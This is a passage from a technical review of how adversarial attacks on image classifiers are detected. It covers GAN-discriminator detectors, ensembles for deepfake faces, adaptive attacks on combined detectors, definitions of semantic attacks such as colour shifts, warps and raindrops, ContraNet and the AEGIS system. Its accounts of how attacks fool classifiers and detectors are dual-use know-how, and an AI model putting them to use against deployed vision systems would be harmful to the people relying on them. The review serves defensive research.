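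The drawback is that somebody must protect the photographs in advance. People can do this against face swaps by marking their own pictures before posting them, but it would not work for most adversarial examples. For instance, a vehicle's camera photographs a traffic sign that nobody has marked, and the attacker alters that one image without training a model on protected ones.

Judging by its title, GEUN generates attacks, so it seems even less like a detector with several discriminators. If it does contain several, they probably help train the generator, as AdvGAN's discriminator does, which would put GEUN in the same group as GMAN and D2GAN.

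### A committee for fake faces

Research on deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered pictures usually meant to deceive people, offers a better example of several discriminators working as a detector. The experiments use GAN discriminators, unlike most of the evidence on detector transfer, although deepfakes are not adversarial examples.

Bencheriet, Abdelmoumène and colleagues (2023), in *Fake face detection based on a multi discriminator deep CNN architecture (MDD-CNN)*, trained the same network design in three ways:

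- The GAN discriminator trained on real faces and the imitations of its own generator.
- The fine-tuned copy started from the GAN discriminator's weights and trained further on 50,000 real faces and 50,000 fakes from StyleGAN, a well-known generator of realistic faces.
- The plain classifier had the same layers but started from scratch, and trained on real and StyleGAN faces without a generator.

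The three networks then vote on whether a face is real. On 10,000 new real faces and 10,000 new StyleGAN faces, the GAN discriminator was right 77.5% of the time, the fine-tuned copy 95.1% and the plain classifier 95.2%. Bencheriet and colleagues report 97.8% for the vote, though they call it accuracy in one place and a true positive rate in another.

A GAN discriminator with an accuracy of 77.5% can improve a committee whose other two members reach 95%, because its vote matters only when they disagree. If all three networks made their mistakes independently, the two stronger ones would disagree on about 9% of faces, and the discriminator would settle roughly three quarters of those cases correctly. The committee would then be right on about 97.7% of faces, almost exactly the reported figure. The match is somewhat surprising, because networks with the same design and training data tend to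 make the same mistakes.

Combining networks can only correct mistakes that the networks don't share. *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (Passos, Jodas and colleagues, 2022) describes another combination, of two image classifiers that were not GAN discriminators. Their accuracy on deepfake videos was 80% and 78% separately, and 93% together.

Bencheriet and colleagues tested their committee only on fakes from StyleGAN, and two of the committee's three members had been trained on StyleGAN fakes. They call their results preliminary and plan to test on other datasets. The vote improved detection of StyleGAN fakes, but we don't know whether it would help with fakes from other generators.

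The GAN discriminator's own result is more informative about transfer because the network apparently learned only from its own generator's fakes; the list of training data shows no StyleGAN faces for it. It still classified 77.5% of the test faces correctly, well above guessing, and further training on StyleGAN faces raised this to 95.1%. Like the scene-statistics detector in the adversarial-example experiments, the network could learn to recognise the new fakes but had not learned enough about them from the old ones.

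### Discriminators on unfamiliar fakes

According to Passos and colleagues, Aduwala and colleagues (2021) tried to detect deepfake videos with an ensemble of GAN discriminators, each trained first alone and then together with a generator. Accuracy was low on datasets not used for training, and Aduwala and colleagues concluded that a GAN discriminator is not viable for detecting deepfake videos.

This is direct evidence of poor transfer in a system with several discriminators, but the review gives no figures, so it is not clear how far accuracy fell. The problem also affects ordinary image classifiers. In a study described in the same review, five of them lost much of their accuracy on a new set of fake faces from YouTube videos.

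In *CIPHER*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about reusing discriminators. They began with the discriminator of ProGAN, a GAN that learns to produce small images before larger ones, and trained it on celebrity photographs from the CelebA-HQ collection. They then fine-tuned it on 15,000 real faces from another collection and 15,000 fakes from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They hoped that a discriminator trained on fakes from two very different kinds of generator would learn to detect flaws that most generators share.

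The discriminator was tested on nine sets of fakes, including images from DALL-E 3 and StarGAN, and the tests were repeated with three collections of real photographs. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the nine sets, with the best of six existing deepfake detectors for comparison.

| Real photographs | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 67.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
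| IMDB-WIKI | 67.6% | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Real Person | 24.8% | 41.7% | 78.3% |

Kim and colleagues give 74.3% as their main result, but it holds for only one of the three collections of real photographs. Fine-tuning made the discriminator worse on the CelebA-HQ photographs, and an existing detector did far better on the Real Person collection. The fakes came from the same nine sources in every test, so the large differences between collections come mainly from the real photographs.

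The F1 scores also make detection look better than it is. If half of the test images are fake, a detector that labels every image fake has an F1 score of 66.7%. The average F1 score of 74.3% corresponds to an average accuracy of 66%. One of the nine accuracies in that average is printed as 100%, which must be a misprint because the F1 score beside it is 74%. Replacing it with 67% would give the printed average.

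CIPHER may also not count as a system with several discriminators. Kim and colleagues describe combining the predictions of discriminators from different generators, but the training procedure they report produces one fine-tuned discriminator. They don't compare an ensemble with its members, so their results don't show what a second discriminator adds, though they are useful as a test of transfer.

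### One discriminator for each attack

None of these systems gives each attack its own discriminator. The formula for the optimal discriminator shows what such a design could achieve. Suppose a designer trains $K$ discriminators, each on clean data and one attack, and let $q_k$ be the distribution of examples from attack $k$. The ideal score of discriminator $k$ is

$$D_k(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q_k(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{q_k(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{1-D_k(x)}{D_k(x)}$$

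Now suppose the designer instead trains one discriminator on an equal mix of all $K$ attacks. Its ideal score is

$$D_{\text{mix}}(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k q_k(x)} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1-D_k(x)}{D_k(x)}}$$

The $K$ separate scores are therefore enough to calculate the single discriminator's score. In the example with three traces, the discriminator for attack A gave a warped photograph 0.62. A discriminator for attack B would give it 0.083, and the formula combines these into 0.15, the score from the discriminator for the mix. If the system flags every input that either specialist scores below 0.5, it flags the same inputs as the discriminator for the mix and wrongly flags the same 10% of clean photographs.

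In theory, separate discriminators cannot catch more attacks from the mix than one discriminator trained on all of them, at the same false positive rate. Their advantages are practical. One attack may be easier for a small network to learn than several, and a designer can add a discriminator for a new attack without retraining the others. Separate scores also indicate which attack produced an input, unlike a single score.

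Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Adversarial defenses via a mixture of generators*, tested a similar specialisation, but with several generators and one discriminator. Their system repairs attacked digits instead of flagging them. Each generator repairs the digit separately, the discriminator scores the results, and the highest-scoring version goes to the classifier.

The experiment compared two ways of training the generators. Either each generator trained on a single known attack, or the generators trained jointly on a mix of attacks, without information about which attack had produced each image. The table shows how many of the repaired digits the classifier labelled correctly. The column for a perfect choice gives the average accuracy when each attacked image goes to the generator trained on that attack.

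| Number of attacks | Specialists, perfect choice | Specialists, chosen by the discriminator | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.6% | 94.9% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 81.3% | 73.9% | 64.2% |
| 9 | 78.2% | 73.9% | 63.3% |

Generators specialized in one type of attack did about 10 percentage points better than jointly trained generators, so knowing the type of attack during training helped. The discriminator also chose reasonably well among the specialists, with results 2 to 7 points below those of a perfect choice.

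The sharp drop from three attacks to five is weak evidence of how hard it is to handle more attacks. One of the two additional attacks adds so much random noise that people can't recognise the digits either, so its images are not adversarial examples as the term is used here. Even the specialist for that attack recovered only 18.9% of the digits.

Discriminators that each specialise in one attack still cover only the attacks the designer chose. *Investigation of ensemble methods for the detection of deepfake face manipulations* (Giatsoglou, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris, 2023) combined models that each specialise in one category of face manipulation. With proper tuning, the ensembles were more accurate than individual models, but how well they generalised depended on having plenty of training data from a diverse set of known manipulations. These models were not GAN discriminators, but the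 same limit should apply to discriminators, because a new attack may leave traces that none of them has learned.

Designers can also update one discriminator as new attacks appear. Yi, Yu and colleagues, in *Incremental Learning of GAN for Detecting Multiple Adversarial Attacks*, presented such a method in 2019. They first trained a GAN on clean images and their labels. When a new attack appeared, they trained the discriminator further on clean images and a few examples of the attack. To make the most of these examples, they repeatedly replaced each one with a slightly changed version:

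$$x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x'_t)\big)$$

Here $J_F$ contains the derivatives of the victim classifier's outputs with respect to the pixel values, so each step moves the image in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive.

With 32 examples of an attack, the updated discriminator had F1 scores between 81% and 91% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, rising to between 90% and 97% with 256 examples. The three attacks were FGSM, a local search and a particle swarm, which improves many candidate images at once. The local search was the hardest to detect.

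This is an early example of a GAN discriminator designed for more than one attack, although it needs examples of each attack to detect it. Yi and colleagues don't report whether the discriminator could still detect FGSM after an update for another attack. It may not, because neural networks often become worse at an old task when they train on a new one. Adding a separate discriminator for the new attack avoids this problem because the existing ones don't change, but the system then needs a rule for combining their outputs.

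### The cost of letting any detector raise the alarm

The simplest rule is to flag an input if any detector flags it. Suppose there are five detectors, each built for a different attack, and each wrongly flags 2% of clean inputs. If they make these errors independently, a clean input passes all five with probability $0.98^5$, or 90.4%, so the system wrongly flags 9.6% of clean inputs. In a stream of 100,000 images, 100 of them adversarial, it would raise about 9,600 false alarms, compared with about 2,000 for one detector.

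If five detectors each wrongly flag 2% of clean images, and one flag is enough to reject an image, the combined false positive rate depends on how much their errors overlap. It ranges from 2%, if all five flag the same clean images, to 10%, if no two flag the same one. To keep the combined rate at 2% with independent detectors, a designer must set each threshold to wrongly flag only 0.4% of clean images, and each detector will then catch fewer attacks.

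Suppose each of the five independent detectors catches 95% of the attacks it was built for and flags 2% of all other inputs, including clean ones. A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms, because the chance that three or more detectors flag the same clean input is about 0.008%. But it would catch only about 0.2% of attacks, because usually only the detector built for an attack flags it. Raising an alarm whenever any detector flags an input would catch 95.4%.

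The right rule for combining the members' outputs depends on what each member can detect. If all five caught 90% of every attack and their errors were independent, a majority vote would catch 99.1%. Voting made sense for the committee of Bencheriet and colleagues because all three members could recognise the same fakes. If the members are specialists, the rule must let one override the others, or a further classifier must learn how to weigh their scores. AEGIS uses one discriminator with six outputs, which avoids the choice.

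### Attackers who know all the detectors

These calculations assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detectors. An adaptive attacker looks for an image that passes all of them at once, so detectors that err independently on ordinary attacks may still all miss the same image. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences together make a strong one by attacking three combined systems with full knowledge of each. None of the systems used a GAN discriminator.

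The first system was feature squeezing, which runs a classifier on an image and on simplified copies of it. One copy has fewer colours, which removes small changes to many pixels. Another is slightly blurred, which removes large changes to a few pixels. If the classifier's outputs differ too much, the system flags the image. The two simplifications are meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses.

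Another system, called specialists+1, combines a classifier for all ten digits with up to twenty specialist classifiers for particular groups of digits. If too few of these classifiers agree on a label, the system treats the image as suspicious.

The remaining system was closest to a set of separate discriminators. He and colleagues combined the binary classifier of Gong, Wang and Ku, the detector network of Metzen and colleagues, and a detector based on the density of internal features. The system flagged an image if any of the three did. If $D_j(x)$ is the score of detector $j$, with positive scores meaning "adversarial", the whole system has the score

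$$D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$$

An attacker with full knowledge can treat three detectors as one detector with a more complicated score. The attacker only has to find an image that fools the classifier and for which $D(x)$ is below zero.

The table shows the average $L_2$ size of the changes that He and colleagues needed. A dash means they give no directly comparable figure for a single component.

| System | Data | No defence | Strongest component | Whole system |
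|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The combined systems made attacks only slightly harder. The three detectors raised the change needed for an attack by about 60%, but it was still imperceptible. The figures for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 look odd because they make the whole system seem easier to defeat than one of its components. The attack on the component probably had not found the smallest change that works. All the figures in the table are therefore upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

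He et al. also tested whether an image designed to evade one detector would evade the others. Images that evaded the binary classifier of Gong et al. also evaded the density detector 96% of the time and the detector of Metzen et al. 43% of the time. Images that evaded the density detector evaded the other two only about 20% of the time. The detectors thus shared many weaknesses, but not all. The attack on the whole system still succeeded because it searched for the weaknesses they had in common.

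This result is consistent with the gains from voting on fake faces, because nobody in those tests was trying to fool the combined detector. A combined detector can be worth having against attackers who don't know about it, provided its members make different errors and its false positive rate remains acceptable. Against a fully informed attacker, the improvement is likely to be modest.

*ATHENA* (2020) agrees that combining two or three defences is unlikely to work against every attack, but argues that many weak defences can complement each other if they are diverse enough. Each weak defence is a classifier trained on images transformed in a particular way, and the system combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. Specialists+1 failed even with up to 21 networks, which shows that using many networks is not enough on its own. However, those networks differed mainly in the digits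 they covered, so the experiment did not test the kind of diversity that ATHENA relies on.

Tramèr's theorem that any robust detector can be converted into a robust classifier is another reason for caution. It also applies to committees of discriminators, because a system that accepts or rejects images counts as one detector no matter how many networks it contains.

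## What makes an adversarial example semantic

Nearly all the attacks on the detectors described so far make small changes to pixel values. The category claim is about semantic attacks, which researchers have defined in several ways.

### Four definitions

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, give the broadest definition. An attacker may change an image $x$ as much as they like, provided that a person still sees the same object in it. If $F$ is the classifier and $\Omega$ stands for human vision, the attacker looks for an image $x^*$ with

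$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*) \ne F(x)$$

Their own attack changes only colour. It relies on shape bias, people's tendency to name an object by its shape more than by its size or texture. The attack describes each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (its brightness). It then shifts every pixel's hue by the same amount $\delta_H$ and every pixel's saturation by the same amount $\delta_S$:

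$$x^*_H = (x_H+\delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x^*_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1), \qquad x^*_V = x_V$$

The attack shifts an image's colors but keeps their value, or brightness, the same, which preserves the object's outline. It tries up to 1,000 random shifts per image, starting with small changes in saturation, until the classifier makes a mistake. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of VGG16, a common image classifier, from 93.6% to 5.7%.

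Such shifts can change pixel values by a large amount. For example, a dull red pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Shifting its hue by a third of the colour wheel gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, a dull green. Two of the three values change by 0.2, more than six times the limit of 8/255 used in many tests of pixel attacks.

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee et al., 2019) defines a semantic attack by the generative model used to make it. The model $G$ takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $a$, each controlling one attribute, such as facial hair or eyeglasses. The attacker searches for attribute settings, rather than pixel values, that make the classifier label $G(x,a)$ differently from $x$. In one example, the attack adds eyeglasses to a woman's face, and a classifier then labels her male. The change is plainly visible but looks natural. Joshi and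 colleagues also found that attacks were more effective when they could adjust more attributes.

*Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar definition, but its model discovers the attributes itself. One is stroke thickness in handwritten digits, and changing it can make a classifier label a 7 as a 1.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, restrict how the pixels change together. An ordinary pixel attack adds a separate change to each pixel and limits the size of each change. A functional attack applies a single function $f$ to all of them:

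$$\text{Pixel attack:}\quad (x_1,\dots,x_n) \to (x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n), \qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

$$\text{Functional attack:}\quad (x_1,\dots,x_n) \to (f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

A functional attack applies the same function $f$ to the colour of every pixel, so two pixels with the same colour still match afterwards. Laidlaw and Feizi also limit how far $f$ can move any colour, and they penalise functions that move similar colours differently. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift applies one rule to every pixel, so it is also a functional attack, although a large shift would exceed Laidlaw and Feizi's limit.

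Pixel attacks and functional attacks can each produce images that the other cannot. For example, if three grey pixels have brightness 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, a pixel attack that can change each by up to 0.03 can produce 0.53, 0.47 and 0.2. A functional attack cannot, because it changes equal pixels equally. It can brighten the picture by a tenth to give 0.55, 0.55 and 0.22, which exceeds the pixel attack's limit. Using both attacks can give 0.58, 0.52 and 0.22, which neither can produce alone. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that the same is true of any greyscale image that contains a bright enough pixel.

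One colour attack lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.0%. Converting every image to greyscale before classification, as a defence, reduced its accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

The attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) moves pixels instead of recolouring them. Each pixel of the new image takes its colour from a nearby point in the original, and a penalty encourages neighbouring pixels to move together. The attack succeeded on more than 99.9% of digits against each of three MNIST classifiers. Such a warp can be almost invisible and still change pixel values greatly. For instance, shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide vertical black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black.

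Whether all such warps are semantic is debatable. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that they tend to rearrange pixels within small regions, especially where colours change sharply, instead of transforming whole shapes. Such a warp may be more like pixel noise than a change of pose.

Laidlaw and Feizi call their attack "functional", and Xiao and colleagues call theirs "spatially transformed". *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021) groups both with colour shifts and rotations as "semantic perturbations". Training a classifier to resist pixel attacks doesn't necessarily protect it from semantic ones. The colour shift lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier from 87.3% to 8.4%. Tsai and colleagues combined hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation changes, and searched for the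 most harmful order. Against this attack, an ordinary classifier kept 47.8% accuracy and a PGD-trained one of the same design kept 25.1%.

### Hard cases

The four definitions disagree about many attacks. The table shows which attacks each of them admits.

| Attack | Same object to a person | Attribute of a generative model | One colour function | Smooth warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD | Only if read literally | No | No | No |
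| Adversarial patch | Only if read literally | Only if the model has a matching attribute | No | No |
| Rotated photograph | If it looks natural | If the model can set the angle | No | Yes, for small angles |
| Simulated raindrops | Yes | Arguably | No | No |
| Colour changes plus rotation | If it looks natural | If the model covers both | Colour changes only | Rotation only |

FGSM and PGD are not semantic under any of the definitions as intended, although the AEGIS paper lists both among its "semantic categories". Hosseini and Poovendran's formula covers both attacks if read literally, since a person still sees a panda in a panda photograph altered by FGSM. But Hosseini and Poovendran also require the new image to look smooth and natural, in contrast to images that contain artificial noise.

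The same requirement excludes most adversarial patches, which are meant to be conspicuous. A patch is not a functional attack either, because it recolours the pixels it covers without changing other pixels of the same colour. The attribute definition is harder to apply, because an attacker using a model that can add eyeglasses to a face can change a small region in a way that resembles a patch but looks ordinary.

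Hosseini and Poovendran are doubtful about rotations because a rotated picture may have black corners and tilted objects. Rotation fits the warping definition better because it is a smooth warp. When a picture turns by 10°, the movements of neighbouring pixels differ by only about a sixth of a pixel.

*Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a GAN to simulate drops of water on a lens or window. The generator adds drops to a clean photograph, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the results from photographs with real drops. The attacker then adjusts the generator's input, a set of 64 random numbers, until the drops mislead a classifier. Joshi and colleagues mention weather as a natural change that attackers could use, but their formal definition requires each number the attacker adjusts to control a specific attribute, and the 64 numbers behind the raindrops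 have no individual meanings.

"Semantic" need not be a yes-or-no property when an attack combines several changes. Several colour changes in a row still amount to one colour function, but adding a rotation takes the attack outside that definition. Tsai and colleagues also tested all five of their semantic changes together with pixel noise. That attack is only partly semantic, and a detector might catch it from the noise alone.

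A diffusion model can redraw a whole photograph, so an attacker who uses one need not stay close to the original pixels. Researchers call attacks without a limit on pixel changes "unrestricted". A redrawn image fits the attribute definition if the attacker controls named properties, but it fits the broadest definition only if people still see the original object. The second condition is easy to violate. Hosseini and Poovendran exclude some natural-looking images made with GANs because they may show an object of a different class.

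Testing an unrestricted attack therefore involves human judgement, and *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for such tests. One of its experiments uses Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift, with participants recruited online and screened for colour blindness. A detector of diffusion-made images would not distinguish adversarial examples from harmless pictures that people had edited with the same model, because it would flag both.

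### Using semantics to detect any attack

Detecting semantic attacks is different from using the meaning of an image to detect attacks in general. ContraNet, which Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*, does the second. It looks for a contradiction between what an image shows and the label that the classifier gives it:

1. The classifier gives the image $x$ a label $y$.
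2. An encoder $E$ summarises low-level features of the image, such as colours and textures. A generator $G$ uses them to draw a new image of the labelled class, $x' = G(E(x), y)$.
3. ContraNet compares $x'$ with $x$ and rejects $x$ if they are too different.

For example, an attacker may alter a sign that bans vehicles over 3.5 tonnes so that the classifier labels it as an 80 km/h speed limit. The generator then produces an image of a speed limit sign, which doesn't match the sign in the original picture. If the classifier had labeled the sign correctly, the generated image would have resembled the original.

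The new image must pass three tests of how well it matches the original, and failing any one leads to rejection. The first uses a comparison network trained to recognize matching pairs of images. The second compares the images using SSIM (structural similarity), a standard formula that requires no training. The third uses a discriminator to score the new image's quality, because a label that contradicts the original tends to produce an unrealistic picture. The discriminator doesn't receive the original image, so an attacker can influence its score only indirectly.

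The AC-GAN detector's generator statistic, which failed on CIFAR-10, relies on an idea similar to ContraNet's. But ContraNet gives its generator features of the image, and it doesn't need a slow search for the closest match. Yang and colleagues trained the encoder and generator on clean images, but added PGD examples to the comparison network's training data.

The table shows the share of adversarial examples that ContraNet caught with its threshold set for a false positive rate of at most 5% (3% in the last column). GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images, and BIM is FGSM applied repeatedly.

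| Attack | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 97.8% | 92.6% | 83.6% |
| BIM | 100% | 97.8% | 93.6% | 83.5% |
| EAD | 94.6% | 99.1% | 89.1% | 77.0% |
| CW | 99.9% | 99.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% |

These are good results, and they vary little between attacks even though training used only PGD examples. But a slightly stricter limit on false alarms reduced detection on CIFAR-10 by 9 to 12 percentage points.

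Yang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, including Orthogonal-PGD, which is designed to fool the classifier and the detector without one goal interfering with the other. With changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy was about 64% when the attack targeted all of ContraNet's components and 38% when it focused on the comparison network, the weakest component.

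Combining ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy to nearly 90%. This exceeds the 85.3% of clean images that the classifier labels correctly on its own because the measure also counts rejecting a mislabelled image as a success. ContraNet's designers ran these tests themselves, and an outsider may find a stronger attack, as the re-evaluation of GAT showed.

When Yang and colleagues allowed much larger changes to the images, those that got past ContraNet began to look like the class the attacker had chosen. An image of a car altered into a recognisable horse is no longer an adversarial example, since a person would agree with the label "horse". ContraNet also has difficulty with classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog, because the image it generates for the wrong breed may not differ enough from the input.

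All these attacks limit the size of the pixel changes, so they don't test how ContraNet would handle a recoloured or rotated photograph. In principle it could work well, because any successful attack makes the label contradict the picture. If a classifier labels a green horse "frog", ContraNet should generate something green and frog-shaped, which wouldn't match the horse. However, its generator learned from ordinary photographs and might also generate a poor green horse when the label is right. ContraNet could then reject harmless recoloured pictures.

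*MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes the same group's earlier system, which combined ContraNet with a first check for large changes. That check looks for irregular variation between pixels, on the assumption that large adversarial changes resemble noise. A uniform change of colour can be large without adding noise, so the check might well miss it.

### Why a realism score struggles

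A GAN discriminator trained on clean images scores how real an image looks, and a recoloured or rotated photograph may look entirely real, since cars come in many colours and people often hold cameras at an angle. The same image could be an ordinary photograph or an adversarial example, depending on how somebody made it, and a detector can't always tell which from the pixels.

The formula for the optimal discriminator shows how much this limits detection. With $p$ and $q$ again standing for the clean and attacked images, suppose that no image is more than $c$ times as common among the attacked images as among the clean ones. If a detector flags the set of images $A$, then

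$$\int_A q(x)\,dx \;\le\; c\int_A p(x)\,dx$$

The left side is the detection rate, and the integral on the right is the false positive rate, so no detector can have a detection rate above $c$ times its false positive rate.

Suppose that clean photographs are tilted by up to 10° in either direction, with every angle equally likely, and that the most harmful angle always lies between 8° and 10°. A fifth of clean photographs are tilted that much, so a detector based on tilt must wrongly flag all of them to catch every attack. Here $c$ is 5, so at a false positive rate of 5% the detector would catch at most 25% of attacks. An optimal discriminator trained on these attacks would give every tilt a score of at least 1/6. If the harmful angles were spread evenly over the whole range, the detector could do no better than guess.

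Raindrops provide some evidence of real overlap. Liu and colleagues sprayed water on a sheet of glass without computing where the drops should go, held it between a camera and a screen, and recorded five seconds of video for each image on the screen. At least one frame misled a classifier for 92% of a set of general photographs, and for 54% and 59% of two sets of traffic signs. A single misleading frame was enough for an image to count, so a typical frame may not have caused a mistake.

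The simulated drops were also similar to real ones. Liu and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and variation of image features in two collections. The distance was 34.0 between simulated and real drops, and 33.3 between two halves of the real collection. A trained discriminator might still distinguish simulated drops from real ones, because collections with similar averages and variation can differ in other ways.

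Where the overlap is large, it may be better to improve the classifier than to reject the images. A driver wants a car to recognise a stop sign in the rain rather than reject every rainy picture. Liu and colleagues found that training the classifier on simulated raindrops lowered the rate at which real raindrops fooled it from 54% to 27% on one set of traffic signs and from 59% to 37% on the other.

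Many other images overlap less with clean photographs. A purple horse is easy to recognise but rare in clean photographs, and a digital rotation may leave black corners that no camera produces. What counts as unusual also depends on where the detector is used. Rotated objects would be unusual among carefully aligned passport photographs, for instance, but common in pictures from a hand-held camera.

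### Whether the attacker's search leaves a trace

One objection to the overlap argument is that the attacker looks for a rotation that makes the classifier fail, rather than choosing one at random. The classifier's response may therefore reveal an attack even when the picture looks ordinary.

The objection is partly right. Every successful attack produces an image that the classifier mislabels, but the classifier labels most clean images correctly. In Hosseini and Poovendran's experiments, VGG16 mislabelled 6.4% of clean images. A detector that recognised all of the classifier's mistakes would catch every successful attack and flag only that 6.4% of clean images, which would be useful to reject anyway. This is consistent with the formula, because mistakes can be up to about 16 times as common among attacked images as among clean ones. The overlap is therefore a much greater problem for a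 detector that judges only realism than for one that checks the label against the picture.

Recognising every mistake a classifier makes requires correctly identifying what each picture shows, which is the classifier's own task. A practical detector has to rely on indirect signs, such as low confidence or a label that changes when the picture is turned slightly. Clean photographs of unusual objects may show these signs too, and an adaptive attacker can look for a rotation that avoids them.

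Some evidence suggests that searching for an adversarial example leaves a trace. When Liu and colleagues trained their generator to put more emphasis on fooling a classifier, the raindrops became less realistic, and the ratio of the two distances rose from 1.02 to 1.18. Kaul and colleagues' detector, which is not a GAN discriminator, also carried over well to a spatial attack. It uses a neural network's internal features, so it may have picked up an effect of the attack that isn't obvious in the picture.

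Some semantic attacks need almost no search, though. Hosseini and Poovendran found that a single random shift of hue misled VGG16 on more than 14% of images. Any trace in these cases must come from the new colours or the classifier's mistake, since the attacker didn't select the shift from many candidates.

A high detection rate on rotated attacks can be misleading if all the clean test images are upright, because the detector may have learned only to recognise rotation. A fair test would include clean images rotated by random angles within the same range, and would report how often the detector flags those that the classifier still labels correctly.

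## AEGIS, a discriminator trained to name attack categories

AEGIS, built by Boughdiri and colleagues, sorts each image into one of six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, patch, functional or geometric. In their terms, a functional attack changes properties such as texture or material, and a geometric attack rotates, shifts, scales or bends the image.

Because AEGIS is an attack-trained detector, the design claim applies to it too.

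### From an image to a category

AEGIS has three stages. The first is a discriminator called SemantiGAN, which assigns a probability to each of the six categories. Boughdiri and colleagues trained it on 100,000 clean images from Tiny ImageNet and 100,000 attacked ones.

The next stage, LAFANet, makes ten altered copies of the image with mild edits such as mirroring, blurring, brightness changes and JPEG compression. An ordinary classifier then labels the original and the copies. The idea is that adversarial changes are often fragile, so a mild edit that leaves a clean photograph's label alone may change the label of an attacked one. LAFANet summarises the classifier's responses in five numbers:

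- The flip score is the share of copies whose label differs from the original's.
- The inconsistency is the share of copies that disagree with the most common label among the copies.
- Two similarity scores compare the original's internal features with the average over the copies, one in an early layer of the classifier and one in a middle layer.
- The entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the object classes, averaged over the copies.

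Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a bus "lemon". If eight of the ten copies go back to "bus" and two stay "lemon", the flip score is 0.8 and the inconsistency is 0.2. If eight stay "lemon" and two go back to "bus", both scores are 0.2. The scores are equal whenever the classifier's label for the input is also the most common label among the copies, so the inconsistency often adds no information.

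The last stage is a small network that turns the five numbers into a category and an uncertainty score. It uses evidential classification, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced. An ordinary classifier's probabilities always sum to one, so an even split between two classes could mean strong evidence for both or hardly any evidence at all. An evidential classifier instead outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of the $K$ classes, and calculates

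$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The numbers $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. Its mean gives the predicted probabilities $\hat{p}_k$, and it narrows as $S$ grows. The uncertainty $u$ is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

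For AEGIS, $K$ is 6. Suppose the network outputs 20 units of evidence for "geometric", 3 for "functional", 1 for "clean" and none for the other categories. The values of $\alpha$ are then 21, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 30. The probability of "geometric" is 21/30, or 70%, and $u$ is 6/30, or 0.2. The table compares this invented case with three others.

| Evidence | $S$ | Probability of "geometric" | $u$ |
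|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 17% | 1.00 |
| 2 geometric, 1 functional | 9 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 20 geometric, 3 functional, 1 clean | 30 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 12 geometric, 12 clean | 30 | 43% | 0.20 |

The last row shows a weakness of $u$. The evidence is split between an attack and a clean image, but $u$ is as low as in the row above because it depends only on the total evidence. In the shuttle scenario of Boughdiri and colleagues, the vehicle rejects a camera frame when $u$ exceeds a threshold, so it would accept a frame with this evidence. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) describes an evidential classifier that rejects images when the entropy of the predicted probabilities is high, and this entropy rises when the evidence conflicts.

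### The reported results

Boughdiri and colleagues tested AEGIS on 10,000 clean images and 10,000 images from each of the five attacks. The AUROC was highest for the two pixel attacks:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.1% |
| PGD | 94.2% |
| Patch | 91.0% |
| Functional | 89.4% |
| Geometric | 88.3% |
| PGD plus geometric, not used in training | 86.5% |

They also removed or replaced one part of the system at a time:

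| Version | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| Without SemantiGAN | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| Without the altered copies | 88.1% | 87.1% |
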